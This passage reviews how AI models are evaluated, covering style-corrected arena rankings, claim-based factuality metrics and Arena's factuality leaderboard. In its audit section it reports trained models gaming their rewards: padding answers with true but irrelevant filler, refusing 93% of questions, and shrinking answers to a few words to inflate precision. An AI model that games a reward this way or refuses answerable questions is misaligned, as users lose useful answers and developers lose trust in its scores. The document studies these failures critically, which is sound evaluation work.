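If style control mainly removes a bias, corrected rankings should agree better with tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, checked this with data from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. They used about 137,000 votes in French that picked a winner, covering 116 models. (Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.)

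They first estimated which features were associated with winning. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in bold text had 27% higher odds of winning when they looked at bold text alone. This fell to 19% when they included other formatting, and to 11% when they also included length and language. Longer answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the estimate for each feature depends on which others are included. LMSYS had seen the same problem. When it left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

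Varied vocabulary had a stronger association than bold text, with 17% higher odds. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the average share of distinct words across every run of 50 words in an answer. This measure was nearly unrelated to length, but they warn that it may partly reflect technical terms.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one prompt, but only 3.1% when they voted after two or more. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

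Correcting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Some models moved even further on the live site, which corrects for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, turning on that correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations for four of them.

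| Benchmark | Models compared | Uncorrected | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks. The full correction lowered it with six and raised it only with Aider Polyglot. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the seven results are not independent, since many of the same models appear in several of them. The results do not establish that the correction makes rankings worse, but they give no sign that it makes them better at identifying capable models. This lack of improvement would be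 expected if long, well-organised answers often come from capable models.

The test did not match GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which moved so far on the live site, with the Epoch index. The benchmarks also focus heavily on science, mathematics and code, whereas visitors to Compar:IA ask about cooking, law and many other subjects. A correction could make a ranking more accurate on those questions without improving its agreement with a mathematics test. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side so readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

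### Narrow leads and rising standards

The order at the top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) made the top two models swap places. Both models were versions of GPT-4, and in each removed vote, one of them had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

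This is a worst case, because the program searched for the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly not have changed which model ranked first. The result mostly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, so first place meant little. Narrow leads also occur outside language model rankings. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to swap the top two NBA teams.

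Replacing people with a judge model didn't help much, as removing 9 of the model's 49,938 verdicts also changed the leader. The ranking from MT-Bench, where experts compared answers to 80 prepared questions, was much harder to change. Its leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, were removed. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the carefully written questions, but MT-Bench covers only six models, so the top two may have been further apart.

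When the leaders are this close, the choice of correction can determine which model ranks first. On hard prompts in the 2024 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first when LMSYS corrected for formatting, but stayed second with a correction for length alone.

Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues compared the 14 pairs of unchanged models that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, probably because they had become used to better AI elsewhere.

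Voters' rising standards can hide models' progress. Based on their ratings, a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often in August 2024 (20.6% of votes) as in May 2023 (19.4%).

Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The method worked because the drift was similar for all the models. The effect of errors that voters miss is harder to remove, because it is larger for models that make more of these errors or word them more convincingly.

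### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

The most direct way to look for errors that voters missed is to reread the answers. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, compared with about 64 for the round one.

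Surge AI sells expert annotation, so it benefits if companies lose faith in public votes. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. If both the voter and the reviewer had to pick a winner, random voting would produce 50% disagreement, so Surge's figure of 52% would mean that the votes were no better than random. That is hard to believe, because experts agreed with 68% of voters, excluding ties, in the study of Arena's search models. The cake pan example shows that a plainly false answer can win a vote, but the 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often that happens.

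## Checking long answers claim by claim

A reviewer who gives a long answer a single verdict has to weigh its true statements against its false ones, and two reviewers may weigh them differently. Claim checking gives each statement its own verdict. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a metric, the share of an answer's atomic claims that the evidence supports. Most later systems for checking long answers, including Arena's, work similarly.

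### How FActScore works

FActScore checks individual claims rather than whole sentences because one sentence can contain both true and false claims. "Marie Curie came from Vienna and won two Nobel Prizes" is right about the prizes but wrong about the city, since Curie came from Warsaw. In biographies written by ChatGPT, Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

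For an answer $y$ with a list of atomic claims $A_y$ and an evidence source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and $|A_y|$ is the number of claims. The result is the answer's factual precision. If Wikipedia supports 21 of an answer's 30 claims, the answer scores 0.70. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answers, so refusals don't affect it.

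The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. They advise against using the metric for debatable questions or with sources that often conflict. The score also depends on what the source contains, because a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts as unsupported.

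### The biography study

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, ranging from famous to obscure, and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from memory, while PerplexityAI could search the web. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography. A second group then looked up each claim on Wikipedia and marked it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. A biography contained between 26 and 41 claims on average, and checking one cost about $4. When two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims.

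InstructGPT's biographies had a precision of 42.5%, ChatGPT's 58.3% and PerplexityAI's 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people who appeared most often in training data to 16% for the rarest. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography, so a test of short answers would miss some of their mistakes. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one.

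A closer look at 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled unsupported also revealed flaws in the labels. Three claims were mislabelled, and five were opinions, such as a journalist's remark that an actor's achievements would prove heroic.

Min and colleagues avoided paying $4 per answer by building a program that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge each claim. They reported an error of less than 2%, but this is the difference between the program's average score and the human average, so claims it wrongly accepts can cancel out claims it wrongly rejects. The figure also comes from choosing the best version of the program for each system. The version that worked best on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, with errors of 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points, was off by 9.9 points on PerplexityAI.

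Changing the models that do the checking can move scores even further. GPT-4 scored 73.1% with one of the original versions of the program and 59.9% with another. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the program with open models in *OpenFActScore* and got 50.1%. The ranking of the ten models they tested barely changed, though, and the new scores correlated with the originals at above 0.99. A FActScore therefore means little unless readers know which checker produced it, but a single checker can still separate models that are far apart. The original scores of these ten ranged from 17% to 73%.

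### Why precision needs a measure of length

In the biography tests, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from 2023, both had a factual precision of about 40%. But Alpaca's biographies had about 17 claims each and Vicuna's about 46, so Vicuna's had roughly 18 supported claims to Alpaca's 7, along with many more unsupported ones. Precision also doesn't measure omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate account of Mary I of England that includes her removal from the line of succession but not how she regained her place and became queen.

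Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, trace the usual remedy to SAFE, a 2024 checker that sets a target number of supported claims, $K$. If an answer has $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision is $S/T$ and its recall is

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

F1@K combines the two in the same way as the ordinary F1.

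With a target of $K = 20$, a short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 9/20, or 0.45, which gives an F1@K of 0.60. A longer answer with 18 supported claims out of 25 has a lower precision of 0.72 but a higher recall of 0.90, which gives an F1@K of 0.80. The longer answer scores higher even though it contains seven unsupported claims and the short one contains only one.

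As long as $S$ is no greater than $K$, this simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T + K}$$

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer above, any claim with a better than 30% chance would do so. A model trained on F1@K would thus benefit from including many guesses that are more likely wrong than right. Some tests of short answers address this problem by penalising errors.

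The recall in F1@K is also much cruder than the recall in the example of Switzerland's neighbours, where the evaluator had a complete list of correct answers. Here any 20 supported claims give full recall, whether or not they include the facts a reader needs. Evaluators also have to choose $K$, and they often use the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding a model whose answers contain many claims can lower every other model's score.

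VeriScore, also from 2024, uses F1@K but extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that evidence could confirm or refute. It should therefore leave out the remark about the actor's heroic achievements. It uses the surrounding sentences when extracting a claim, and it checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. SAFE had included a step that removed claims irrelevant to the prompt. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriScore's developers argued this step also removed many verifiable claims. VeriScore therefore gives credit for any supported claim, even if it is irrelevant to the prompt.

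### An audit of five training methods

Some developers now use claim-based scores to train models as well as to test them. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods that train models to be more factual. FLAME and FactAlign train the model on stored answers that the developers have already scored. The other three, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and receives a reward for each.

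None of the published results reproduced in full. The table gives one or two main results for each method.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary training, as judged by a model | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on short questions, excluding refusals | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
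| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

FLAME made answers more factual, but the claim that this did not reduce helpfulness was not supported. KnowRL's gain reproduced only because its metric excludes refusals. The trained model refused 93% of 500 questions, compared with 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its score of 5.7% is two correct answers out of the 35 questions it attempted.

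Some of the failures may have more to do with the reproduction than with the methods. FLAME's code is not public, so Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method with substitute components. They retrained FactAlign without some of its training data, but FactAlign's released model did improve on its starting point, by 2.7 points. They trained FactGRPO for only about a tenth of the published number of steps. They wrote to all five teams about the discrepancies, but only FAITH's team had replied by the time of writing.

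The researchers then applied all five methods to the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and used VeriScore to score its biographies and its answers to general factual requests. No method made a substantial improvement. FAITH produced the highest precision on biographies, but only because it shortened the model's answers from 274 words to about three. These biographies contained an average of 0.6 claims, and their F1@K was 0.037. FactGRPO improved F1@K on biographies by 0.017 once irrelevant claims were filtered out, but this gain was no longer significant when $K$ rose from 20 to 23.

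Amatya and colleagues ran each training method only once, and a larger model or longer training might give better results. More generally, they found that the choice of evidence source, target length or relevance filter affected scores more than the training method did. A developer could therefore mistake a higher score caused by a change in the metric's settings for evidence that the model had become more factual.

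### How a reward for supported claims invites filler

FactGRPO shows how a claim-based score can go wrong as a training target. The main part of its reward is

$$\frac{S}{1 + T}$$

where $S$ is again the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. Suppose a model writes a biography with 10 claims, 6 of them supported. Its reward is 6/11, or about 0.55. If it adds ten true statements about the person's home town, the reward rises to 16/21, or about 0.76, though the reader has learned nothing more about the person. Amatya and colleagues call such true but irrelevant statements filler.

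The incentive is strongest when the model has no information about the subject. A plain admission of ignorance contains no claims and scores zero. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one version of the trained model wrote that it had no information, but then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. It scored 0.93 out of 1. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

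FactGRPO's full reward also includes a relevance term. A judge model compares the answer with a reference answer and adds 0.1 to the reward if it prefers the new one. This bonus is too small to outweigh the reward for a page of filler. The version that wrote about garden designers was trained without the relevance term, but a second version trained with it behaved much the same.

For every model that wrote answers of normal length, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered VeriScore's precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. These drops are upper limits, because the language model that labelled relevance was too strict. When two people checked its labels, they agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

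In the audit, answers with more filler earned higher rewards, so longer training could well produce more of it. But the audit doesn't show that the reward caused the existing filler, because the untrained model wrote about as much as the trained one. Filtering removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from FactGRPO's biographies and 1.4 from the untrained model's. On general requests, the averages were 4.4 for FactGRPO and 4.0 for the untrained model. FactGRPO received only a tenth of the planned training, which may have been too little to change the amount of filler.

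### How much the score depends on the checker

Even splitting an answer into claims is unreliable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. It sometimes counted a bare song title as a claim, or counted the same fact twice in slightly different words. Two of the researchers inspected 300 extracted items by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

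The evidence source made a bigger difference. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. For answers of normal length, precision was about 20 points lower with Wikipedia. The untrained model's score, for example, fell from 35% to 14%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, probably because many true details about a person are missing from their article. The ranking also changed, with FLAME and FactGRPO scoring below the untrained model on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia.

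Evaluators of summaries often count any claim that isn't in the original document as an error, which creates a similar problem. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries written by people with summaries by five recent models, using FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and a fourth checker, FaStFact. When the checkers used outside evidence, the human summaries scored higher on average with all four. But on one dataset, which asked for accessible explanations of scientific papers, the human summaries fell below the models' average when only the source document counted as evidence. The human writers had added background that was true but not in the paper. People in this study agreed with the scores based on outside evidence, ranking the human summaries above each model's in at least 66% of comparisons, even though they found some of the models' summaries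 more coherent.

Two members of Amatya's team checked VeriScore's accuracy by labelling 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They judged each claim using only the web search results shown with it. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

If VeriScore accepted 40 of 100 claims, errors at those rates would mean that about 39 of the 40 were supported, but so were about 21 of the 60 it rejected. The true precision would be about 60%, not 40%. The rates may not hold for claims in general, because the researchers balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims and the figures leave out claims on which the two labellers disagreed. The labellers agreed only 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50.

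Still, the audit makes it likely that VeriScore understates how much of an answer is true. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. The 65% figure doesn't include these mistakes, because the labellers used only the evidence they were given. Comparisons between models may be less affected, provided VeriScore makes the same mistakes about as often for each model.

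### Giving more weight to important claims

FActScore gives every claim equal weight, which is wrong for many questions. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, an answer that says "nine" and then correctly describes eight of them will have high precision even though it gets the number wrong.

Wanner and colleagues measured how little such an error affects the score. They took GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions and had the model make two altered copies of each, one with the most important fact removed and one with it falsified. They also designed a metric, VITAL. A language model labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, and only the vital claims count towards precision.

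| Questions | Metric | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single answer | VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | VITAL precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

On questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. On open-ended questions, VITAL did little better than FActScore. A request for a biography has no single key fact, and the labelling model marked about 11 of 29 claims as vital, compared with about 4 of 22 for single-answer questions.

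Neither metric detected when the key fact was missing, because precision only covers what an answer contains. To detect omissions, Wanner and colleagues had a language model list the vital facts in source documents and then checked whether each answer included them. On single-answer questions, the share of vital facts included fell from 52% to 27% when the key fact was missing.

They also tried a warning that flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. On single-answer questions, it flagged 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the originals. Some of those warnings may have been justified, because nobody had confirmed that the original answers were correct. Even so, a warning that flags nearly half of ordinary answers would be of limited use unless a person reviewed the flagged answers.

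A claim can also be minor to the question but important to the reader. A wrong dose mentioned in passing could do more harm than a wrong answer to the question itself, so some medical rubrics weight errors by harm.

### Testing metrics with known errors

Researchers can test a metric without asking people whether its verdicts are right, by corrupting a correct answer by a known amount and checking whether the answer's score falls accordingly. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, did this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google. They paraphrased a correct answer to each question and made four increasingly inaccurate versions, for 500 answers in all.

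One answer was about American independence. In the first corrupted version, the date of the Declaration changed from 4 July to 5 August 1776. In the next, the year became 1781, then the federal holiday became "an unofficial event", and finally the colonies won their freedom from Spain instead of Britain.

Gharsallah and colleagues compared claim-based checkers with six judge models that gave each answer an overall score for correctness, and gave both the correct answer for reference. They measured how consistently scores fell as errors increased using Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the scores always fall and 0 if there is no relationship. Tau ranged from −0.94 to −0.96 for the claim-based checkers and from −0.70 to −0.86 for the judge models. The size of the language model made almost no difference to the claim-based checkers' results.

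The test somewhat favours claim checking, because each version has more changed facts than the last, and claim-based checkers count wrong facts. The judges were fairly small open models from 2025 or earlier, so stronger judges might do better. Because every checker was given the correct answer, the test doesn't measure how well a checker finds evidence on the web.

The independence example again shows that some errors matter more than others. The first three corrupted versions still correctly answered the question "Who did the United States win its independence from?", and only the last, which mentioned Spain, got it wrong. A metric that fell steadily across all four versions would do well in this test, but a reader who only wanted the answer would see one large drop in quality at the end.

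### Separating search errors from judgement errors

When a checker wrongly rejects a claim, it may have failed to find the evidence or misinterpreted it. Better search would help only with the first problem. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated the two problems by recording which passages reached the model that gave the verdict. They used 293 single claims that human annotators had already labelled, mostly as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

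They first made searching easy by giving the checker small collections of passages that the annotators had selected. A single search then retrieved all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still gave wrong verdicts on many of them. In 34 cases it answered "not enough information" when the evidence was sufficient to decide the claim, and in 33 of those the search had retrieved the complete evidence.

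In 15 of the 33 cases, the model gave no definite verdict. In one, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the model did not rule out that it was a horror film. In the other 18, the model gave a definite verdict but an automatic safeguard overturned it. For example, one claim said that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right passage and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed up that verdict, the safeguard changed it to "not enough information".

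The researchers then had the checker search full collections, including more than 20 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset. On the Wikipedia claims, almost all the loss came from claims that the annotators had labelled as lacking enough information. For these claims, the checker now found pages on the same subject and usually declared the claim supported or refuted when it should have abstained. Letting it search several more times did not measurably help.

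These results come from a model with 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had used the 293 claims while developing their system. Ten models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, judged the same claims using identical passages, and all of them sometimes answered "not enough information" where the annotators had given a definite verdict.

The distinction helps explain VeriScore's low accuracy on rejected claims. Its human auditors relied on search results instead of their own knowledge, so when they judged a rejected claim to be supported, the evidence was in those results. Most of VeriScore's mistaken rejections were therefore probably errors of judgement, which more searching would not have fixed.

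### What newer checkers improve

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) try to avoid faulty splitting by keeping sentences whole. Their system maps which people, places and other things a sentence connects. If the connections are simple, it checks the sentence as it stands. Otherwise, it checks each connection separately and searches again for any it can't settle, always with the full sentence available for context.

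Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both systems covered. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each type of verdict so that a checker can't score well by calling everything supported. When the possible verdicts were supported, refuted and not enough information, ElementCheck scored 57% and VeriScore 52%. When the verdict was only whether the evidence supported the sentence, both scored about 74%. ElementCheck is therefore better at distinguishing false statements from unproven ones, but this would hardly change a score such as FActScore or F1@K, which treats the two alike.

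*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses wasted searches and false claims that checkers accept. Most checkers search separately for each claim, even when ten claims concern the same person. EAVer groups related claims, skips the search when its confidence is high, and reuses what it has already found. Its main version used about 3 searches per answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE.

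On two benchmarks, EAVer wrongly accepted 42% and 36% of unsupported claims, compared with 55% and 50% for VeriScore. VeriFastScore, an earlier system that checks claims in batches, did slightly better than EAVer on the first benchmark, at 38%, and about the same on the second.

VeriScore looks far more lenient here than in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, where it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted. Part of the reason is that the audit's figure is a share of accepted claims, while Zheng and colleagues report a share of unsupported ones. But the gap remains when both results are expressed as shares of unsupported claims, since the audit's figures imply that VeriScore accepted fewer than one in ten of these. The two studies used different answers and labels, and the audit's figures exclude disputed claims, which are probably the hardest to judge. VeriScore's error rate on one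 set of answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

Neither ElementCheck nor EAVer checks whether a claim answers the prompt. In a biography of Diego Suarez, both would give full credit to true statements about garden designers.

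## Adding fact checks to Arena's votes

Voters can miss a wrong date in a well-written answer, while claim checkers give credit for filler as long as it is true. On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines fact checks with votes, so a model must be both accurate and popular to reach the top. The ranking covers Text Arena, the site's general section, and Search Arena, where models can use the web. The standard leaderboard still ranks models on preference alone, so visitors have to switch the new ranking on.

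### From a battle to a factuality outcome

Arena fact-checks a random sample of its battles, which are contests between two anonymous answers. A program extracts the atomic claims from both answers and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. Arena's examples of checkable claims include the US president's age and technical details such as the default setting of a software function. It excludes claims about whether the president is doing a good job or how old a boy in a made-up story is.

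Search agents, which are AI systems that look for evidence online, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena uses several agents per claim and adjusts their raw estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. This adjustment is meant to calibrate the estimates, so that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 are true. Unlike FActScore's yes-or-no verdicts, a probability can indicate uncertainty.

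The next step is to average the probabilities within each answer. Suppose a visitor asks about the Suez Canal. Answer A makes four claims, which the agents rate at 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.15. The last rating is low because the answer gives the canal's opening year as 1896, when it opened in 1869. A's average is 0.76. Answer B makes two claims, rated at 0.97 and 0.95, so its average is 0.96.

A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, converts the gap between the averages into a result for the battle:

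$$y_{\text{fact}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B)/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$ are the two averages, and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how large a gap has to be to count as a clear win. With an illustrative temperature of 0.1, the gap of −0.20 gives A about 0.12 and B about 0.88. If B's lead were only 0.02, A would get about 0.45 and B about 0.55. Arena calls this a soft outcome because, unlike a single vote, it can record a narrow win.

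The real temperature makes factuality outcomes vary as much as human votes do. Most votes are 0 or 1, so many factuality outcomes must also be close to 0 or 1. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 128,000 Arena battles from 2024 and 2025, in which 69% of the votes picked a winner. Even if all the other votes counted as ties, matching that variation would require a typical factuality outcome of roughly 0.1 or 0.9, so a typical gap in accuracy has to count as a fairly decisive win.

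### Answers with no checkable claims

Some answers make no claims that the agents can check, so they have no average. Arena handles them as follows.

| Answers with checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | Soft outcome calculated from the gap |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made the claims |
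| Neither | None, so the battle counts only as a vote |

Arena treats abstention as a credible alternative to a false answer, so it never penalises a model for making no claims. It relies on the votes to discourage models from abstaining too often, since people rarely prefer an answer that tells them nothing.

Even without the votes, a model would do better to make one very safe claim in each answer than to make none. Most claims are true, so a model that never made any would tie most of its fact-checked battles and end up with a middling factuality rating. Against a long answer with an average of 0.87, making no claims earns a tie, but a single claim rated at 0.99 earns about 0.77 at the same illustrative temperature.

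The rules also create an odd jump in the factuality outcome. An answer with an average of 0.60 would presumably count as true on the whole and tie with a rival that makes no claims. If the rival made one claim rated at 0.99, the same answer would get only 0.02. The factuality outcome therefore favours short, cautious answers, and the votes have to offset that bias.

### Combining votes with fact checks

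Arena gives each model a single rating that has to explain both its votes and its factuality outcomes. A program finds the set of ratings, $\beta$, that minimises a composite loss:

$$L(\beta) = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{vote}}(\beta) + w\,L_{\text{fact}}(\beta) + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The weight $w$ is the share given to factuality, 25% by default. The last term is a small ridge penalty, which discourages extreme ratings. Each of the other two losses measures how badly the ratings predict one kind of result. If the ratings give A a probability $p$ of beating B and the result is $y$, the loss for that battle is

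$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\,\right]$$

For a vote, $y$ is 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and 0.5 for a tie. For a fact check, $y$ is the soft outcome. Ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings minimise the same loss using only votes.

Suppose there are only two models, the ridge penalty is negligible, and each loss is an average over its own battles. Model A wins 45% of the votes, which puts it about 35 points behind model B. But A is more accurate, and its factuality outcomes average 0.68. The best-fitting probability is then the weighted average of the two results:

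$$0.75 \times 0.45 + 0.25 \times 0.68 \approx 0.51$$

A moves ahead of B by about 5 points. With a weight of 20%, A would have reached only 0.496 and stayed just behind.

Averaging matters because Arena has far more votes than fact-checked battles. If the program summed the losses instead, the votes would far outweigh the fact checks, and a weight of 25% would have much less effect than it appears to. The smaller number of fact checks also makes the ratings less certain. Arena notes that the margins of error tend to widen as the factuality weight rises.

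### The findings of July 2026

By the launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims. Over 1.3 million came from about 130,000 battles in Text Arena, and over 700,000 from about 40,000 battles in Search Arena. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Answers averaged 5 claims in Text Arena and nearly 10 in Search Arena.

The checker found 87% of the claims in Text Arena and 89% of those in Search Arena to be true. Web search may improve accuracy by more than this difference, because Arena automatically sends Search Arena the prompts that seem to need the web. The models in Text Arena therefore face fewer questions about recent events and other things they can't know from memory.

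At these rates, many answers could still contain an error. If each claim independently had an 87% chance of being true, only about half of answers with five claims would be free of errors. The real share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in answers on difficult subjects. Models were most accurate in mathematics and reasonably accurate in software, medicine and science. They were least accurate on legal and government questions, although Arena describes the differences between fields as slight.

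Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. Most models with high preference scores lost points as the factuality weight rose. A weak correlation alone would produce much of that pattern, because the models that score highest on one measure usually score closer to average on another that is only loosely related. The falling scores therefore don't show that voters favour inaccurate models. Models with higher preference scores had a weak tendency to be more accurate.

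The providers differed more clearly.

| Provider | Effect of a higher factuality weight | Factuality of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores mostly rose or stayed flat | Steadily improving |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Scores mostly rose or stayed flat | Fell with Grok 4.1, then improved |
| Anthropic | Scores mostly fell or stayed flat | About level over the past year |
| Google | Scores mostly fell or stayed flat | About level, with Gemini 2.5 still its most accurate series |
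| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 fell heavily | Much improved, but still behind other leading labs |

Baidu's Ernie 5.1 also fell heavily. Most open-source models lost points, though Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 did not. According to Arena, people generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate.

A model that loses points can still come first if it started far enough ahead or its rivals lose more. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as joining Text Arena on 27 July. *Claude Opus 5 with Max Reasoning Tops LMSYS Arena Leaderboards*, from Daily News, then reported that two settings of the model held first and second place with factuality switched on. Daily News is a weak source, since its summary suggested that the model's name might be a typo, but the result is consistent with Arena's method.

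The July comparison also leaves out newer models. GPT-6 Astra joined Text Arena in September, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 among the additions in November. These models might not follow the pattern of their predecessors. The notes for November and early December record no change to the factuality ranking.

### How much accuracy already affects votes

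If voters noticed most errors, adding fact checks would make little difference. Fradkin and colleagues ran the closest outside test of this, although they studied Arena's votes and not its factuality ranking. They had a judge model, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, style and which model wrote the answer affected people's choices.

Accuracy had the largest effect of any factor measured, but mainly because voters avoided very inaccurate answers. If two answers came from the same model and were alike in style, an average user would choose one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect 10 over a 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one would win 60% of the time, so extra length could more than make up for the difference between a 7 and a 10. These figures exclude cases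 in which the user rejects both answers.

Accuracy counted for even less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. Where that tendency was one standard deviation stronger, the perfect answer's share fell from 57% to 54%. Fradkin and colleagues also estimated that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, but this estimate depends on their assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well.

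These results help explain how individual votes can reflect accuracy while the ranking of models barely does. Only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy came from differences between models, and the rest came from differences between answers from the same model. Voters who reject a model's worst answers may still tell us little about which of two good models makes fewer small mistakes.

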